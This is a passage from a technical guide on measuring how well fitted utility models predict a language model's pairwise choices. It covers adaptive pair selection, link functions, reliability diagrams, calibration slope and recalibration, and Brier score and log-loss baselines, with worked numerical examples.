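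More data reduce the error, but Vojnović and Yun show that the accuracy of the estimated utilities also depends on how well the comparisons connect the options. If the researcher compares food items mainly with each other and political outcomes mainly with each other, every prediction across the two groups depends on the few pairs that join them, and extra answers about pairs within each group don't help.

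Jayasinghe and colleagues cite an analysis of 101 data sets of human comparisons, mostly of students' work, which suggests that about ten comparisons per item are generally enough for a reliable scale. But reliability there means that different judges would agree on the scale, which doesn't establish that options with a predicted 95% chance of being chosen are chosen 95% of the time.

Estimating a separate variance for each option can improve the fit when the language model chooses less consistently on some options than on others. For example, a vague outcome might get mixed answers against almost any alternative. With equal variances, the utility model would predict probabilities too close to 0 or 1 when comparing that outcome with very good or very bad ones. Giving the outcome its own large variance moves all of these probabilities closer to one half.

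The same flexibility can fit noise. Mazeika and colleagues had only about nine pairs per parameter. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* fixed the variances and had 25 comparisons for each of its 500 means, although each comparison was a single reading in one order. If an option beats a few close rivals unanimously by chance, its fitted variance can be too small, which makes the model's predictions for it against all other options too extreme. Held-out accuracy won't show this, because it doesn't depend on the variances. To test whether free variances help, a researcher can fit the data with free and with fixed variances and compare the cross-entropy on held-out pairs.

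### Choosing the next pair from the current fit

Mazeika and colleagues used earlier results to choose most of their pairs. They fitted a first model to the 500 random pairs, then repeatedly chose more pairs, asked about them and refitted the model. In each round, they drew up to 500 unused pairs for which the gap between the two fitted means was among the smallest 10% and the number of earlier comparisons involving the two outcomes was among the lowest 20%. If too few pairs qualified, they relaxed these limits, then filled any remaining places at random.

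Focusing on close pairs saves queries when the aim is a ranking. If the language model clearly prefers world peace to a coffee mug, asking about that pair adds little information about their order, while asking about a close pair helps determine which option ranks higher. Mazeika and colleagues report that the method gives higher accuracy than random sampling for the same number of queries.

But close pairs are unlike the pairs a researcher would usually want to predict. Suppose the means follow a normal distribution and all options have the same standard deviation, set so that the language model picks the more popular option 90% of the time on average, which is about the figure for GPT-4o. Predicted probabilities then lie between 0.35 and 0.65 in the closest tenth of pairs, while in half of all pairs the more popular option has a probability above 0.98. A fit trained mainly on close pairs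 has to extrapolate to most of the others.

Small errors on close pairs can add up to larger errors on distant ones. Suppose 20 equal steps separate two options in the ranking, and the fit gives the better option in each step a probability of 0.55. The logistic model then predicts that the top option is chosen over the bottom one with probability 0.98. If the language model's actual frequency in each step is 0.53, the same calculation gives 0.92. An error of 0.02 is far too small to detect with 20 answers, so the fit could look well calibrated on close pairs while being noticeably overconfident on distant ones. This happens only if the errors run in the same direction, since independent errors would partly cancel.

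The choice of pairs also depends on the earlier answers, including their chance errors. Jayasinghe and colleagues point out that this makes the observations dependent and can bias the estimates. They also cite education researcher Bramley's warning that adaptive selection inflates the reliability scores of human comparisons. Their proof that the estimates converge on the true values as data accumulate relies on choosing some pairs at random. Random selection is a sensible precaution here too, because it produces direct comparisons between distant options.

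The test pairs should be a random sample of all pairs. Mazeika and colleagues sampled theirs this way, so the close pairs in their fitting data don't distort what their 92% accuracy for GPT-4o measures. It is safest to draw the test pairs before the adaptive procedure starts, because the procedure favors close pairs. Their 500 outcomes form about 12,500 pairs in the closest tenth, and the procedure selects roughly 8,500 pairs after the first round. A test set drawn from the remaining pairs could contain far too few close ones and so overstate how well the fit predicts a typical pair.

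A random sample of pairs may still be the wrong test for a particular use. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* draws its main comparisons from the top and bottom thirds of each fitted ranking. These comparisons depend only on the order of the outcomes, but predicting how often a language model would choose the top outcome in such pairs would require checking calibration specifically on pairs whose outcomes are far apart in the ranking.

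### Adding the fit's own predictions as labels

Mazeika and colleagues describe an optional last step. The program finds unqueried pairs for which the fitted utilities predict one winner with a probability above some threshold, adds these predictions to the data as "pseudolabels", and fits the utilities again. Machine-learning researchers use the same technique to train classifiers when labelled examples are scarce.

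The effect on calibration depends on what the program records as the label. If it records a certain win, the step makes the fit overconfident. Suppose the fit correctly gives x a probability of 0.96. The language model would pick the other option about once in 25 answers, but the new label gives that option no wins, so the refit widens the utility gap. If the label is instead the predicted probability itself, the refit doesn't change the utilities, because they already match the new labels. The data set then looks much larger than it is, so any error bars computed from it are too small.

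The added labels can outnumber the real data. In the example with a normal distribution of means and an average confidence of 90%, about 59% of all pairs have a favorite with a probability above 0.95. With a threshold of 0.95, the program would add roughly 69,000 labels to Mazeika and colleagues' 8,965 real comparisons. Few of the added labels would reverse a predicted winner, so accuracy could stay the same or rise while the probabilities became much too extreme.

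The appendix describing the procedure gives defaults for the other settings but not for this threshold. It also does not specify which kind of label the program adds or whether the main fits included the step. Mazeika and colleagues have released their code, and researchers who reuse it for a calibration check should make sure the step is off. If they want to keep it, they can fit the utilities with and without it and test both versions on the same held-out pairs.

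### The tails of the two link functions

If the researcher multiplies the horizontal scale of the logistic curve by 1.702, the normal and logistic curves never differ by more than 0.01. But a difference of 0.01 is large where the probability is close to zero. The table gives the predicted chance that the language model picks the less favored option for utility gaps measured in standard deviations of the difference between the two utilities.

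| Gap in standard deviations | Normal curve | Matched logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.159 | 0.154 |
| 2 | 0.023 | 0.032 |
| 3 | 0.0014 | 0.0060 |
| 4 | 0.00003 | 0.0011 |

When two options are three standard deviations apart, the logistic curve predicts more than four times as many choices of the less favored option as the normal curve. At four standard deviations, it predicts about 35 times as many. Such gaps are common for decisive language models. In the example with an average confidence of 90%, a third of random pairs are more than three standard deviations apart.

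Vojnović and Yun find that the choice of model can matter for estimating utilities, although their clearest cases involve choosing among more than two options. They describe it as folklore that different models of paired comparisons predict about equally well. That is plausible for predicting winners, since both curves always favor the option with the higher utility. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) warns that logistic estimates can be biased when the true link function is different.

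Adaptive selection makes a wrong link function more harmful. When close pairs dominate the fit, the fitted curve matches the true one near a probability of one half, where both are almost straight, but its predictions in the tails depend on the chosen link function. Suppose the language model's choices follow a logistic curve but the researcher fits a normal one to mostly close pairs. At a utility difference of three standard deviations, the fit predicts that the model chooses the less favored option 0.14% of the time, while the true figure is 0.83%, so the fit is overconfident for distant pairs. A logistic fit to choices that follow a normal curve is underconfident for those pairs.

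The normal curve also penalizes rare, surprising answers more than the logistic curve does. If the language model picks the less favored option at a gap of four standard deviations, that answer adds 10.4 to the loss under the normal curve and 6.8 under the logistic curve. A few answers that the counting program misread can therefore narrow the gaps more in a Thurstonian fit than in a logistic one.

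Telling the curves apart takes many answers. With 20 answers about one pair at three standard deviations, both curves predict that the less favored option will probably never win. Over 100 such pairs, the normal curve predicts about 3 wins in 2,000 answers and the logistic curve about 12, which is usually enough to distinguish them. But a tail heavier than the normal curve predicts doesn't prove the logistic model right. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) notes that an average of several Thurstonian models need not be Thurstonian, so mixing different orderings of the options could also change the shape of the tail.

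## Drawing and reading a reliability diagram

A reliability diagram plots observed frequencies against predicted probabilities. Weather forecasters use it to check rain forecasts, and it works the same way for predicted choices. If a utility model is calibrated in the weak sense, its points lie close to the diagonal, where the observed frequency equals the predicted probability.

### The procedure

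The researcher first orders every held-out pair so that the option the fit favors comes first. Each pair then has a predicted probability, between 0.5 and 1, that the language model picks the first option, and a frequency with which it does. This reordering loses no information, because the two options' frequencies add up to one.

Next, the researcher sorts the pairs by prediction and divides them into groups called bins. Each bin is plotted as a point, with its average prediction on the horizontal axis and its average frequency on the vertical axis. A point below the diagonal means the language model picks the favored options less often than predicted, so the fit is overconfident there, while a point above it means the fit is underconfident.

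Bins can have equal widths or hold equal numbers of pairs. Equal widths work badly for a decisive language model. In the earlier example with an average confidence of 90%, about 59% of pairs have a prediction above 0.95, so they would all go into the last of ten equal bins between 0.5 and 1. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) also reports that bins with equal numbers of cases give more accurate estimates of calibration error. It helps to label both axes in log-odds as well, because 0.98 and 0.998 are almost the same point on an ordinary axis although their odds differ by a factor of about ten.

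Even a perfectly calibrated fit won't put every point on the diagonal, since the frequencies contain sampling noise. Bröcker and Smith (2007), in *Increasing the reliability of reliability diagrams*, introduced consistency bars, which show the range of frequencies to expect if the predictions are right. To draw them, a program uses the predicted probabilities to simulate as many answers for each pair as the language model gave, then recomputes the average for each bin. It repeats this a thousand times, and each bin's bar spans the middle 95% of its simulated averages. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021), in *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*, distinguish these bars from confidence bars, which surround the observed frequency and give a range for its true value.

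Simulating consistency bars from each pair's own prediction assumes strong calibration. A fit that is calibrated only on average can produce points outside these bars, because its errors on individual pairs may not cancel in a small bin. To test weak calibration, the researcher can instead resample whole pairs with replacement, keeping all the answers about a pair together, and compute confidence bars. This is also the right method for token probabilities, because they have no sampling noise and simulated consistency bars would have zero width. Both kinds of bar will tend to be too narrow if errors in a few utilities affect many pairs, since pairs that share an option are not fully independent.

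### Why the prediction decides which option comes first

If the first option is always the one that the language model chose more often, a perfect fit looks underconfident. Suppose the language model is indifferent between two options and the fit correctly predicts 0.5. In ten answers, the language model will usually choose one option more often by chance, and the larger share averages 0.62. The diagram would then show a prediction of 0.5 and a frequency of 0.62. The same effect gave the random chooser of Mazeika and colleagues an average confidence well above one half.

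The problem also affects pairs with a real favorite. If the true probability and the prediction are both 0.6, the favored option wins a majority of ten answers 63% of the time, and its share in those cases averages 0.70. The other option wins 17% of the time, and the diagram would then show a prediction of 0.4 beside an average frequency of 0.64. Both points lie above the diagonal, even though the prediction is exactly right. If the option with the higher predicted probability comes first instead, its frequency averages 0.6. This requires held-out pairs, because answers used in the fit influence which option gets the higher prediction.

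Selecting pairs by their results causes the same error. Suppose half the pairs have a true probability of 0.8, the other half have 0.95, and the fit predicts both correctly. Among the pairs in which the favored option wins all ten answers, the average prediction is 0.93, but the observed frequency is 1 because the pairs were selected for unanimity. A researcher who checked only these pairs would wrongly conclude that the fit was too cautious. Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, gives the example of supermarket products that sold no units on a given day. Since no forecast is below zero, the forecasts for these products were all too high, however good the forecasting method. He recommends grouping cases by the prediction and averaging the outcomes. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) explains that judging forecasts only after extreme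 events makes even the best ones look poor and rewards forecasters who exaggerate.

Psychologists found a version of this problem in studies of human judgement. In *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994) reanalyzed three studies. In the same data, people looked underconfident when the analysis averaged their stated probabilities at each objective probability, and overconfident when it averaged the outcomes at each stated probability. Random error in the stated probabilities can produce both patterns. For a utility model, grouping by prediction is the right choice because a user has the prediction and wants to know how often the language model will choose the option. If noisy utilities make the predictions too extreme, this method correctly treats the noise as a flaw in the fit.

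### A worked example

Suppose a researcher samples 16 answers for each of 500 held-out pairs, eight in each order, and sorts the pairs into five bins of 100. For simplicity, every pair in a bin has the same prediction. The consistency range in the table is the 95% range for the 1,600 answers in each bin.

| Predicted | Observed | Gap | Consistency range | Prediction after dividing the utility gaps by 1.5 |
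|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.02 | 0.526–0.574 | 0.533 |
| 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.627–0.673 | 0.602 |
| 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.08 | 0.729–0.771 | 0.675 |
| 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.832–0.868 | 0.761 |
| 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.939–0.961 | 0.877 |

All five points lie below the diagonal, so the fit is overconfident. The first point's gap could be due to chance, but the other four points are far outside their ranges. In the top bin, the fit predicts that the language model will pick the less favored option 5% of the time, but the model picks it about 12% of the time.

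Researchers commonly summarize such a table by the expected calibration error, the average distance between prediction and frequency, weighted by the share of pairs in each bin:

ECE = Σ (share of pairs in the bin) × | average frequency − average prediction |

Here each bin has a weight of one fifth, so the error is (0.02 + 0.05 + 0.08 + 0.09 + 0.07)/5 = 0.062. On average, the predictions are wrong by about six percentage points. Because the formula uses absolute values, the number doesn't show whether the fit is overconfident or underconfident.

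### The calibration slope

The calibration slope supplies the direction. It is the factor β in

log-odds of the frequency = β × log-odds of the prediction

A slope of 1 is ideal. Below 1, the predictions are too extreme, and above 1 they are too close to one half. The method goes back to David Cox's 1958 paper *Two further applications of a model for binary regression*. *Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization* (2026) sets out the version that medical researchers use, which adds an intercept to detect predicted risks that are too high or too low overall. Choices between two options don't need an intercept. Writing a pair in the opposite order reverses the sign of both log-odds but leaves the intercept unchanged, so the equation can hold for both orders only if the intercept is zero.

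In the example, the log-odds of the five predictions are 0.20, 0.62, 1.10, 1.73 and 2.94, and those of the frequencies are 0.12, 0.41, 0.71, 1.15 and 1.99. The averages are 1.32 and 0.88, so a simple estimate of the slope is their ratio, about 0.66. With real data, a better method is to fit the equation to the individual answers by logistic regression, which gives 0.67 here. Regression still works when the answers to a pair are unanimous, but the ratio can't be computed because a frequency of 1 has infinite log-odds.

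Slopes this low also occur in medicine. In *Calibration*, Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) describe a logistic model of coronary artery disease developed on 5,677 patients at 18 centers. When other researchers tested it on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck, the slope was 0.63. Van Calster and colleagues name overfitting as a common cause of predictions that are too extreme, as a slope below 1 indicates. Overfitting is also a common cause in utility models fitted to too few comparisons.

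A slope near 1 doesn't establish calibration. The documentation of the calibration software calzone describes a model that is overconfident at low and high probabilities and underconfident in between. These errors can offset each other and give a slope of exactly 1, even though the points curve around the diagonal. Position bias and random answers can also bend the diagram, so the researcher should look at the points before relying on the slope.

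### Repairing an overconfident fit

If the slope describes the diagram well, a single constant can correct the predictions. In a logistic model, the log-odds of a prediction are the utility gap, so multiplying them by 0.66 is the same as dividing every gap by about 1.5. The top prediction falls from 0.95 to 0.877, close to the observed 0.88, and the others come equally close (see the last column of the table). The expected calibration error drops from 0.062 to 0.003. In a Thurstonian model, the researcher can instead multiply all the standard deviations by a constant, which reduces the effect of each gap on the predicted probability without changing the means. The best constant is slightly different because the link function is different.

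Machine-learning researchers call this correction temperature scaling. It changes only the utility model's predictions and has nothing to do with the temperature at which the language model generates its answers.

The researcher has to fit the constant on pairs that are not in the final test. After fitting, the slope on the pairs used to fit it is exactly 1, as with an unpenalized logistic fit, so that slope provides no new evidence. The constant also reflects some of the chance variation in those pairs. With 250 pairs, 16 answers each and the spread of predictions in the example, sampling noise alone gives the slope a standard error of about 0.03, and real errors on individual pairs increase it.

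To test an image classifier in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) used separate sets of 20,000 images to learn the correction, 5,000 to choose the bins and 25,000 to measure the remaining error. A researcher with 500 held-out pairs could learn the constant on 250 and test it on the other 250, then swap the halves and average the two results.

Rescaling the utilities by one constant also helps diagnose the misfit. If it brings all the points onto the diagonal for new pairs, the fitted utilities had the right spacing between options up to a common scale. If the points still lie on a curve, no rescaling will remove the misfit.

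### How the bins affect the result

The choice of bins can change the diagram considerably. Dimitriadis and colleagues plotted the same 92 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, with 9, 10 and 11 equal-width bins, and the three diagrams looked drastically different. Bins with equal numbers of cases don't fully solve the problem, because many forecasts can share a value at the boundary between two bins. This can also happen with utility models if many pairs have nearly equal predictions.

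With few answers, the expected calibration error is also too high on average. Chance moves every bin off the diagonal, and because the error uses absolute values, deviations above and below the diagonal don't cancel. If the fit in the example were perfectly calibrated but the researcher had asked about only 20 pairs per bin, once each, the error would still average about 0.07, more than the badly overconfident fit got above. With the full 8,000 answers, it would average only about 0.008. A reported error is therefore hard to interpret without either the number of answers or the error expected from a perfectly calibrated fit, which the simulation used for the consistency bars also gives.

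Roelofs and colleagues measured this bias using artificial data generated from image classifiers whose true calibration they knew, and found it was largest for perfectly calibrated classifiers. The bias also affected the choice between ways of correcting a classifier, which researchers often base on this measure. Choosing by the standard version, with 15 equal-width bins, gave the best correction for three of ten classifiers, while choosing by an alternative called the sweep estimator gave it for seven. The sweep estimator increases the number of equal-size bins until adding another would stop the observed frequencies from rising from bin to bin. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses it for language models. Another method estimates the squared error that chance contributes to each bin and subtracts it. In the tests by Roelofs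 and colleagues, subtraction worked better for perfectly calibrated classifiers and the sweep estimator worked better for miscalibrated ones.

Wide bins can also make the error look too small. Suppose a bin from 0.7 to 0.8 contains equal numbers of pairs with predictions of 0.72 and 0.78. The language model picks the favored option 80% of the time in the first group and 70% in the second. The average prediction and the average frequency are both 0.75, so the point lies exactly on the diagonal, even though every prediction is off by 0.08. Kumar and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, binning never increases the calibration error and can hide nearly all of it. For their image classifier, 15 bins gave an error of about 0.02, but finer bins showed that the true error was at least twice as large.

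Narrower bins reduce this cancellation but contain fewer answers. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) calculates how the number of bins affects a statistical test of calibration. Once the bins are narrow enough to reveal the misfit, the test's signal-to-noise ratio is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of bins, so using four times as many bins halves the ratio. A sensible precaution is to draw the diagram several times with different numbers of bins and report only conclusions that hold for all of them.

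The average absolute error doesn't always require bins. *V-ECE* (2026) estimates it using a fitted recalibration curve and shows that the estimate is unbiased if the curve is always on the correct side of the diagonal, even if its height is wrong. In the worked example, all five points lie below the diagonal, so the error equals the overall average prediction minus the overall average frequency, 0.750 − 0.688 = 0.062. A researcher who already knew from other pairs that the fit was overconfident everywhere could subtract the two averages without using bins.

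### Isotonic regression instead of bins

Isotonic regression fits the calibration curve without requiring the user to choose a number of bins. It assumes only that the true frequency never falls as the prediction rises, and finds the non-decreasing curve closest to the data. Machine-learning researchers have long used it to correct miscalibrated predictions, but *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) describes its use for drawing reliability diagrams as recent.

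The calculation, known as the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm, sorts the pairs by prediction and finds neighbors whose frequencies go down instead of up. It replaces both frequencies with their average and repeats this until no frequency is lower than the one before it. Suppose five pairs, sorted by prediction and each with the same number of answers, have frequencies of 0.50, 0.62, 0.56, 0.70 and 0.69. The second and third are in the wrong order, so both become 0.59. The fourth and fifth are too, so both become 0.695. The curve is now 0.50, 0.59, 0.59, 0.695, 0.695. Each flat stretch acts as a bin, and the data determine where it begins and ends.

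In simulations by Dimitriadis and colleagues, this curve came closer to the true frequencies than ordinary bins did at every sample size, except when the true curve was almost flat. In that case, a very small number of bins did slightly better. The fitted curve's consistency band comes from the same kind of simulation as the bars, with the program refitting the curve to each artificial data set.

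Isotonic regression assumes that choice frequency never falls as the predicted probability rises. This is usually reasonable for a utility model, since a larger predicted advantage should go with more frequent choices, but it means the curve can't show a real decline. If the utility model gives its most extreme predictions to options that the language model chooses inconsistently, frequencies may fall at the top of the range, and the algorithm will average the decline into a flat stretch. A long flat stretch is therefore a reason to look at the pairs inside it.

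A researcher can also correct the predictions by replacing each one with the height of the isotonic curve at that point. This can fix curved diagrams that a single constant can't, but it needs more data than fitting a constant. It also makes separate test pairs even more important, because the corrected predictions match the average frequencies on the original pairs by construction. The correction may predict a tie between two options with different utilities, and the corrected probabilities no longer follow from utility differences through the original link function.

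### Plotting single pairs

None of these curves tests strong calibration, because each one averages over pairs with similar predictions. To test it, the researcher plots each pair as its own point, with the prediction on the horizontal axis and the frequency on the vertical axis. Some scatter is inevitable even when the predictions are correct. For example, if the fit correctly predicts 0.75 and the language model answers each pair 16 times, it chooses the favored option between 9 and 15 times in about 96% of pairs.

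Suppose instead that the true probability is 0.95 in half of these pairs and 0.55 in the other half. The average is still 0.75, so the reliability diagram looks perfect with any number of bins. But about 44% of the pairs now fall outside the range from 9 to 15, and the scatter plot shows two clusters, one above the diagonal and one below. Neither dividing the gaps by a constant nor isotonic regression can separate the clusters, because all the pairs have the same prediction.

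If the true probabilities vary around 0.75 with a standard deviation of 0.05, the variance of the observed frequencies is only 20% larger than sampling noise alone would produce. A viewer would probably miss errors this small, but 500 such pairs are enough to detect them.

*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) gives a formula for estimating the size of the misfit. An answer Y is 1 if it is the favored option and 0 otherwise. If Y and Y′ are independent answers with the same true probability f of being 1, and p is the prediction, then (Y − p)(Y′ − p) averages (f − p)², the squared error of the prediction. The noise drops out because chance deviations in the two answers are unrelated.

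Chatterjee and Barber study cases with only one outcome each, such as a patient who either has a disease or doesn't. They therefore sort the cases by prediction and multiply the errors of neighboring cases, which measures weak calibration without bins. They also prove that no method can estimate this error reliably for every pattern of misfit, however large the sample, because predictions on a continuous scale almost never repeat exactly. Their method doesn't overestimate the error on average, but it can miss a misfit that changes rapidly from one prediction to the next.

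With a language model, both answers can come from the same pair, so the product measures the strong error directly and needs no assumption about neighboring predictions. Averaging it over all combinations of n answers gives, for each pair,

(f̂ − p)² − f̂(1 − f̂)/(n − 1)

where f̂ is the observed frequency. The second term removes the sampling noise. A single pair can have a negative value, but the average over many pairs estimates the mean squared misfit. For the two clusters it is 0.04, and its square root, 0.2, is the typical error of a prediction.

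If half the answers come from each order of the options, the researcher should compute the formula's second term separately for each order, using the number of answers in that order, and subtract a quarter of the sum. A language model with a position bias has a different choice probability in each order, so fixing the split makes the overall frequency less variable than the original second term implies. A researcher who uses exact token probabilities from both orders does not need to subtract anything.

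After measuring the misfit, the researcher should read the pairs furthest from the diagonal. If many of them share an option that wins more often than predicted against every opponent, its estimated utility is probably too low. If an option instead wins more often than predicted against some opponents and less often against others with similar utilities, no single utility for that option can fit all its choices.

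## Scoring the predictions with the Brier score and log-loss

A reliability diagram shows where a fit goes wrong, but its summary error depends on the bins and can be zero for a fit that predicts one half for every pair. A scoring rule needs no bins and gives each prediction a penalty that depends only on the prediction and the answer. The score is the average penalty over the answers about held-out pairs, and lower is better.

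### Two scores that reward the true probability

Let q be the utility model's predicted probability that the language model picks x (previously written p(x, y)), and let p now be the true probability that it does. Let Y be 1 if an answer picks x and 0 if it picks y. The two standard scores for one answer are

Brier score = (Y − q)²

log-loss = −Y log q − (1 − Y) log(1 − q)

Glenn Brier proposed the Brier score in 1950. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025), he wanted a score that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit. Log-loss is the cross-entropy that the fitting program minimizes, computed here on pairs the program has not used.

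Both scores are strictly proper, which means that the average penalty is lowest when q = p and higher everywhere else. For the Brier score, the language model picks x with probability p, so the average penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

Only the first term on the right depends on q, and it is zero when q = p. For log-loss, the average penalty is −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q), and its slope with respect to q is (q − p)/(q(1 − q)). The slope is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above p, so the minimum is again at q = p.

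Some plausible scores lack this property. One example, from the teaching notes *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026), is the absolute error |Y − q|, which is lowest on average at q = 1 whenever p is above one half. If p is 0.8, a prediction of 0.8 has an average absolute error of 0.32 and a prediction of 1 has 0.20, so a researcher who used this error would favor overconfident fits. A score based on accuracy is less misleading but still doesn't single out the true probability. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, describe a score that awards a point when the outcome predicted to be most probable occurs. They class it as proper but not strictly proper, because any prediction on the same side of one half as the true probability also gets the best average score.

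### The avoidable part of a score

The term p(1 − p) in the average Brier score comes from the language model's own randomness, and no prediction can reduce it. The avoidable part is (q − p)². Average log-loss splits in the same way, into H(p) + D(p, q), where

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

D(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

H(p) is the entropy of the choice, which is largest when p is one half and zero when the choice is certain. D(p, q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of q from p. It is zero when q = p and positive otherwise.

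Suppose the language model picks x 80% of the time and the fit predicts 0.9. The average Brier score is 0.17, of which 0.01 is avoidable. The average log-loss is 0.545, of which 0.044 is avoidable. More than 90% of each score therefore comes from the language model's randomness.

This makes raw scores a poor way to compare fits to different language models. A perfect prediction has an average Brier score of 0.25 if the language model picks each of two options half the time, but only 0.02 if it picks one of them 98% of the time. An excellent fit to a language model with weak preferences can therefore score worse than a mediocre fit to one with strong preferences. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores are directly comparable only if they refer to exactly the same set of cases.

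Scoring two fits on the same answers also makes the comparison much more precise. Suppose one fit predicts 0.8 and another 0.9 for a group of pairs whose true rate is 0.8. If both are scored on the same answers, about 256 are enough for the difference of 0.01 in their Brier scores to be twice its standard error. If each fit has its own set of answers, each set needs about 6,400.

Published scores also use different scales. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) uses Brier's original definition, which adds the squared errors for all outcomes and ranges from 0 to 2. It notes that half this sum is now commonly called the Brier score. The score of 0.17 would be 0.34 on the original scale. Log-loss in this example is 0.545 with natural logarithms and 0.786 with base-2 logarithms.

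### Scoring answers or frequencies

Researchers often compare q with the observed frequency f̂ of n answers instead of scoring each answer separately. The average squared error is then

(q − p)² + p(1 − p)/n

Averaging several answers leaves the avoidable part of the squared error unchanged but lowers the floor, because it removes some of the answers' randomness. With ten answers and p = 0.8, the floor is 0.016 instead of 0.16. The prediction of 0.9 gets 0.17 against single answers, 0.026 against ten-answer frequencies and about 0.012 against hundred-answer frequencies, although it is off by 0.1 each time. So squared errors from studies with different numbers of answers per pair can't be compared directly. Token probabilities have no sampling noise, so their floor for a fixed prompt is zero.

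If a study publishes its frequencies, anyone can convert the squared error for a pair into the exact Brier score per answer by adding f̂(1 − f̂). Log-loss needs no conversion because it is linear in the answers, so scoring the frequency with the usual formula gives the same average as scoring each answer separately, however many answers there are.

Subtracting the entropy of the observed frequency from the log-loss is meant to leave only the avoidable part, but even a perfect prediction then has a remainder above zero on average. Small samples are often more lopsided than the true probabilities, so their entropy is too low on average. With ten answers and a perfect prediction of 0.8, the remainder averages 0.057, which is more than the avoidable loss of 0.044 from predicting 0.9 instead.

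### Confident errors and clipping

The Brier score for one answer can be at most 1, but log-loss has no maximum. If a fit gives the chosen option a probability of one in a million, the log-loss is 13.8, and at one in a trillion it is 27.6. At a probability of zero it is infinite, and a single such answer makes the average for the whole test infinite.

Suppose the language model picks x 99% of the time. If the fit gives the other option a probability of one in a million, the avoidable log-loss is 0.08. If it gives one in a trillion, the avoidable log-loss is 0.22. The avoidable Brier score is 0.0001 in both cases. Log-loss is therefore the better check on large utility gaps, where two very different gaps can give almost the same probability. But if the counting program misreads a few answers, they can dominate the average log-loss.

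Rounding can also cause infinite penalties. A program using standard 64-bit numbers rounds the cumulative normal probability to exactly 1 beyond about 8.3 standard deviations. In the earlier example with an average confidence of 90%, about 0.7% of random pairs are that far apart. Computing the logarithm of the small probability directly, instead of subtracting the large one from 1, avoids this problem.

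The usual remedy is clipping, which raises any prediction below a small number ε to ε and lowers any prediction above 1 − ε to 1 − ε. The result can depend heavily on ε. Suppose ten out of 10,000 answers contradict predictions that are practically certain. These ten answers add 0.035 to the average log-loss if ε is 10⁻¹⁵, but only 0.005 if ε is 0.01. Clipping at 0.01 also makes predictions of 0.99 and 0.99999 identical, so it hides overconfidence near 0 and 1.

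*Large-scale probabilistic predictors with and without guarantees of validity* (2015) calls clipping an ad hoc solution and, instead of clipping, reports the Brier score alongside log-loss. *RCProb* (2026) also reports both scores, partly because the Brier score doesn't depend on clipping.

*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) offers a more principled interpretation of clipping. Suppose people act on a prediction only if it exceeds a threshold, which depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Apart from a correction that doesn't depend on the fit, clipped log-loss measures their average regret over thresholds between ε and 1 − ε, spread evenly on the log-odds scale. Clipping at 0.01 therefore suits someone whose thresholds always lie between 1% and 99%. A study that clips should state ε and repeat the calculation with a different value.

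The two scores can rank fits differently. Suppose half the pairs have a true rate of 0.98 and half have 0.6. Fit A predicts 0.9999 and 0.6, while fit B predicts 0.98 and 0.7. The avoidable Brier score is 0.0002 for A and 0.005 for B, but the avoidable log-loss is 0.043 for A and 0.011 for B. Waghmare and Ziegel note that proper scores can rank imperfect forecasts differently even with unlimited data. *Modelling Competitive Sports* (2017), which fits logistic models to match results, uses log-loss as its main measure because it can also be read as a likelihood. When the two scores rank fits of a utility model differently, one fit is usually worse on close pairs and the other on lopsided ones, so the researcher should score those pairs separately.

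### Baselines

A Brier score of 0.204 needs a baseline for comparison. The simplest baseline predicts one half for every pair, which gives a Brier score of exactly 0.25 and a log-loss of 0.693 whatever the language model answers. If a fit scores worse than this on held-out pairs, its probabilities are less useful than a constant prediction of one half, even if its accuracy is high.

A second baseline is the same fit, recalibrated with a correction learned on other pairs. Its improvement over the original fit shows how much of the loss came from a wrong scale. The third is the noise floor, the score that the true choice probabilities would get. For the Brier score, averaging f̂(1 − f̂) × n/(n − 1) over pairs estimates this floor. For log-loss, a rough estimate is the entropy of f̂ plus 1/(2n), though the 1/(2n) term is too large for pairs with nearly unanimous answers.

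The table applies these baselines to the 500 pairs in the worked reliability diagram, where the calibration slope was about two thirds. It assumes that half the pairs in each bin have a true rate 0.1 above the bin's average and the other half 0.1 below it.

| Predictions | Brier score | Log-loss |
|---|---|---|
| One half for every pair | 0.250 | 0.693 |
| The original fit | 0.204 | 0.601 |
| The fit after dividing the utility gaps by 1.5 | 0.200 | 0.583 |
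| The true choice probabilities | 0.190 | 0.554 |

The original fit's Brier score is 0.0145 above the floor. Recalibration removes 0.0045 of this, and the remaining 0.010 comes from differences between pairs that received the same prediction. Correcting the scale would therefore make this fit almost perfectly calibrated in the weak sense but leave most of its avoidable error.

Gneiting and Raftery describe a skill score that expresses such results as a share of the distance from a reference forecast's score to an ideal forecast's score. If the reference always predicts one half and the ideal scores at the noise floor, the original fit covers 76% of the distance and the recalibrated fit 83%. Meteorologists usually take perfect foresight as the ideal, which would give the original fit only 18%, mainly because the language model's answers vary. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are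 generally improper, so choosing between fits by the raw score is safer, with the percentage used only to describe the result.

### Calibration and sharpness

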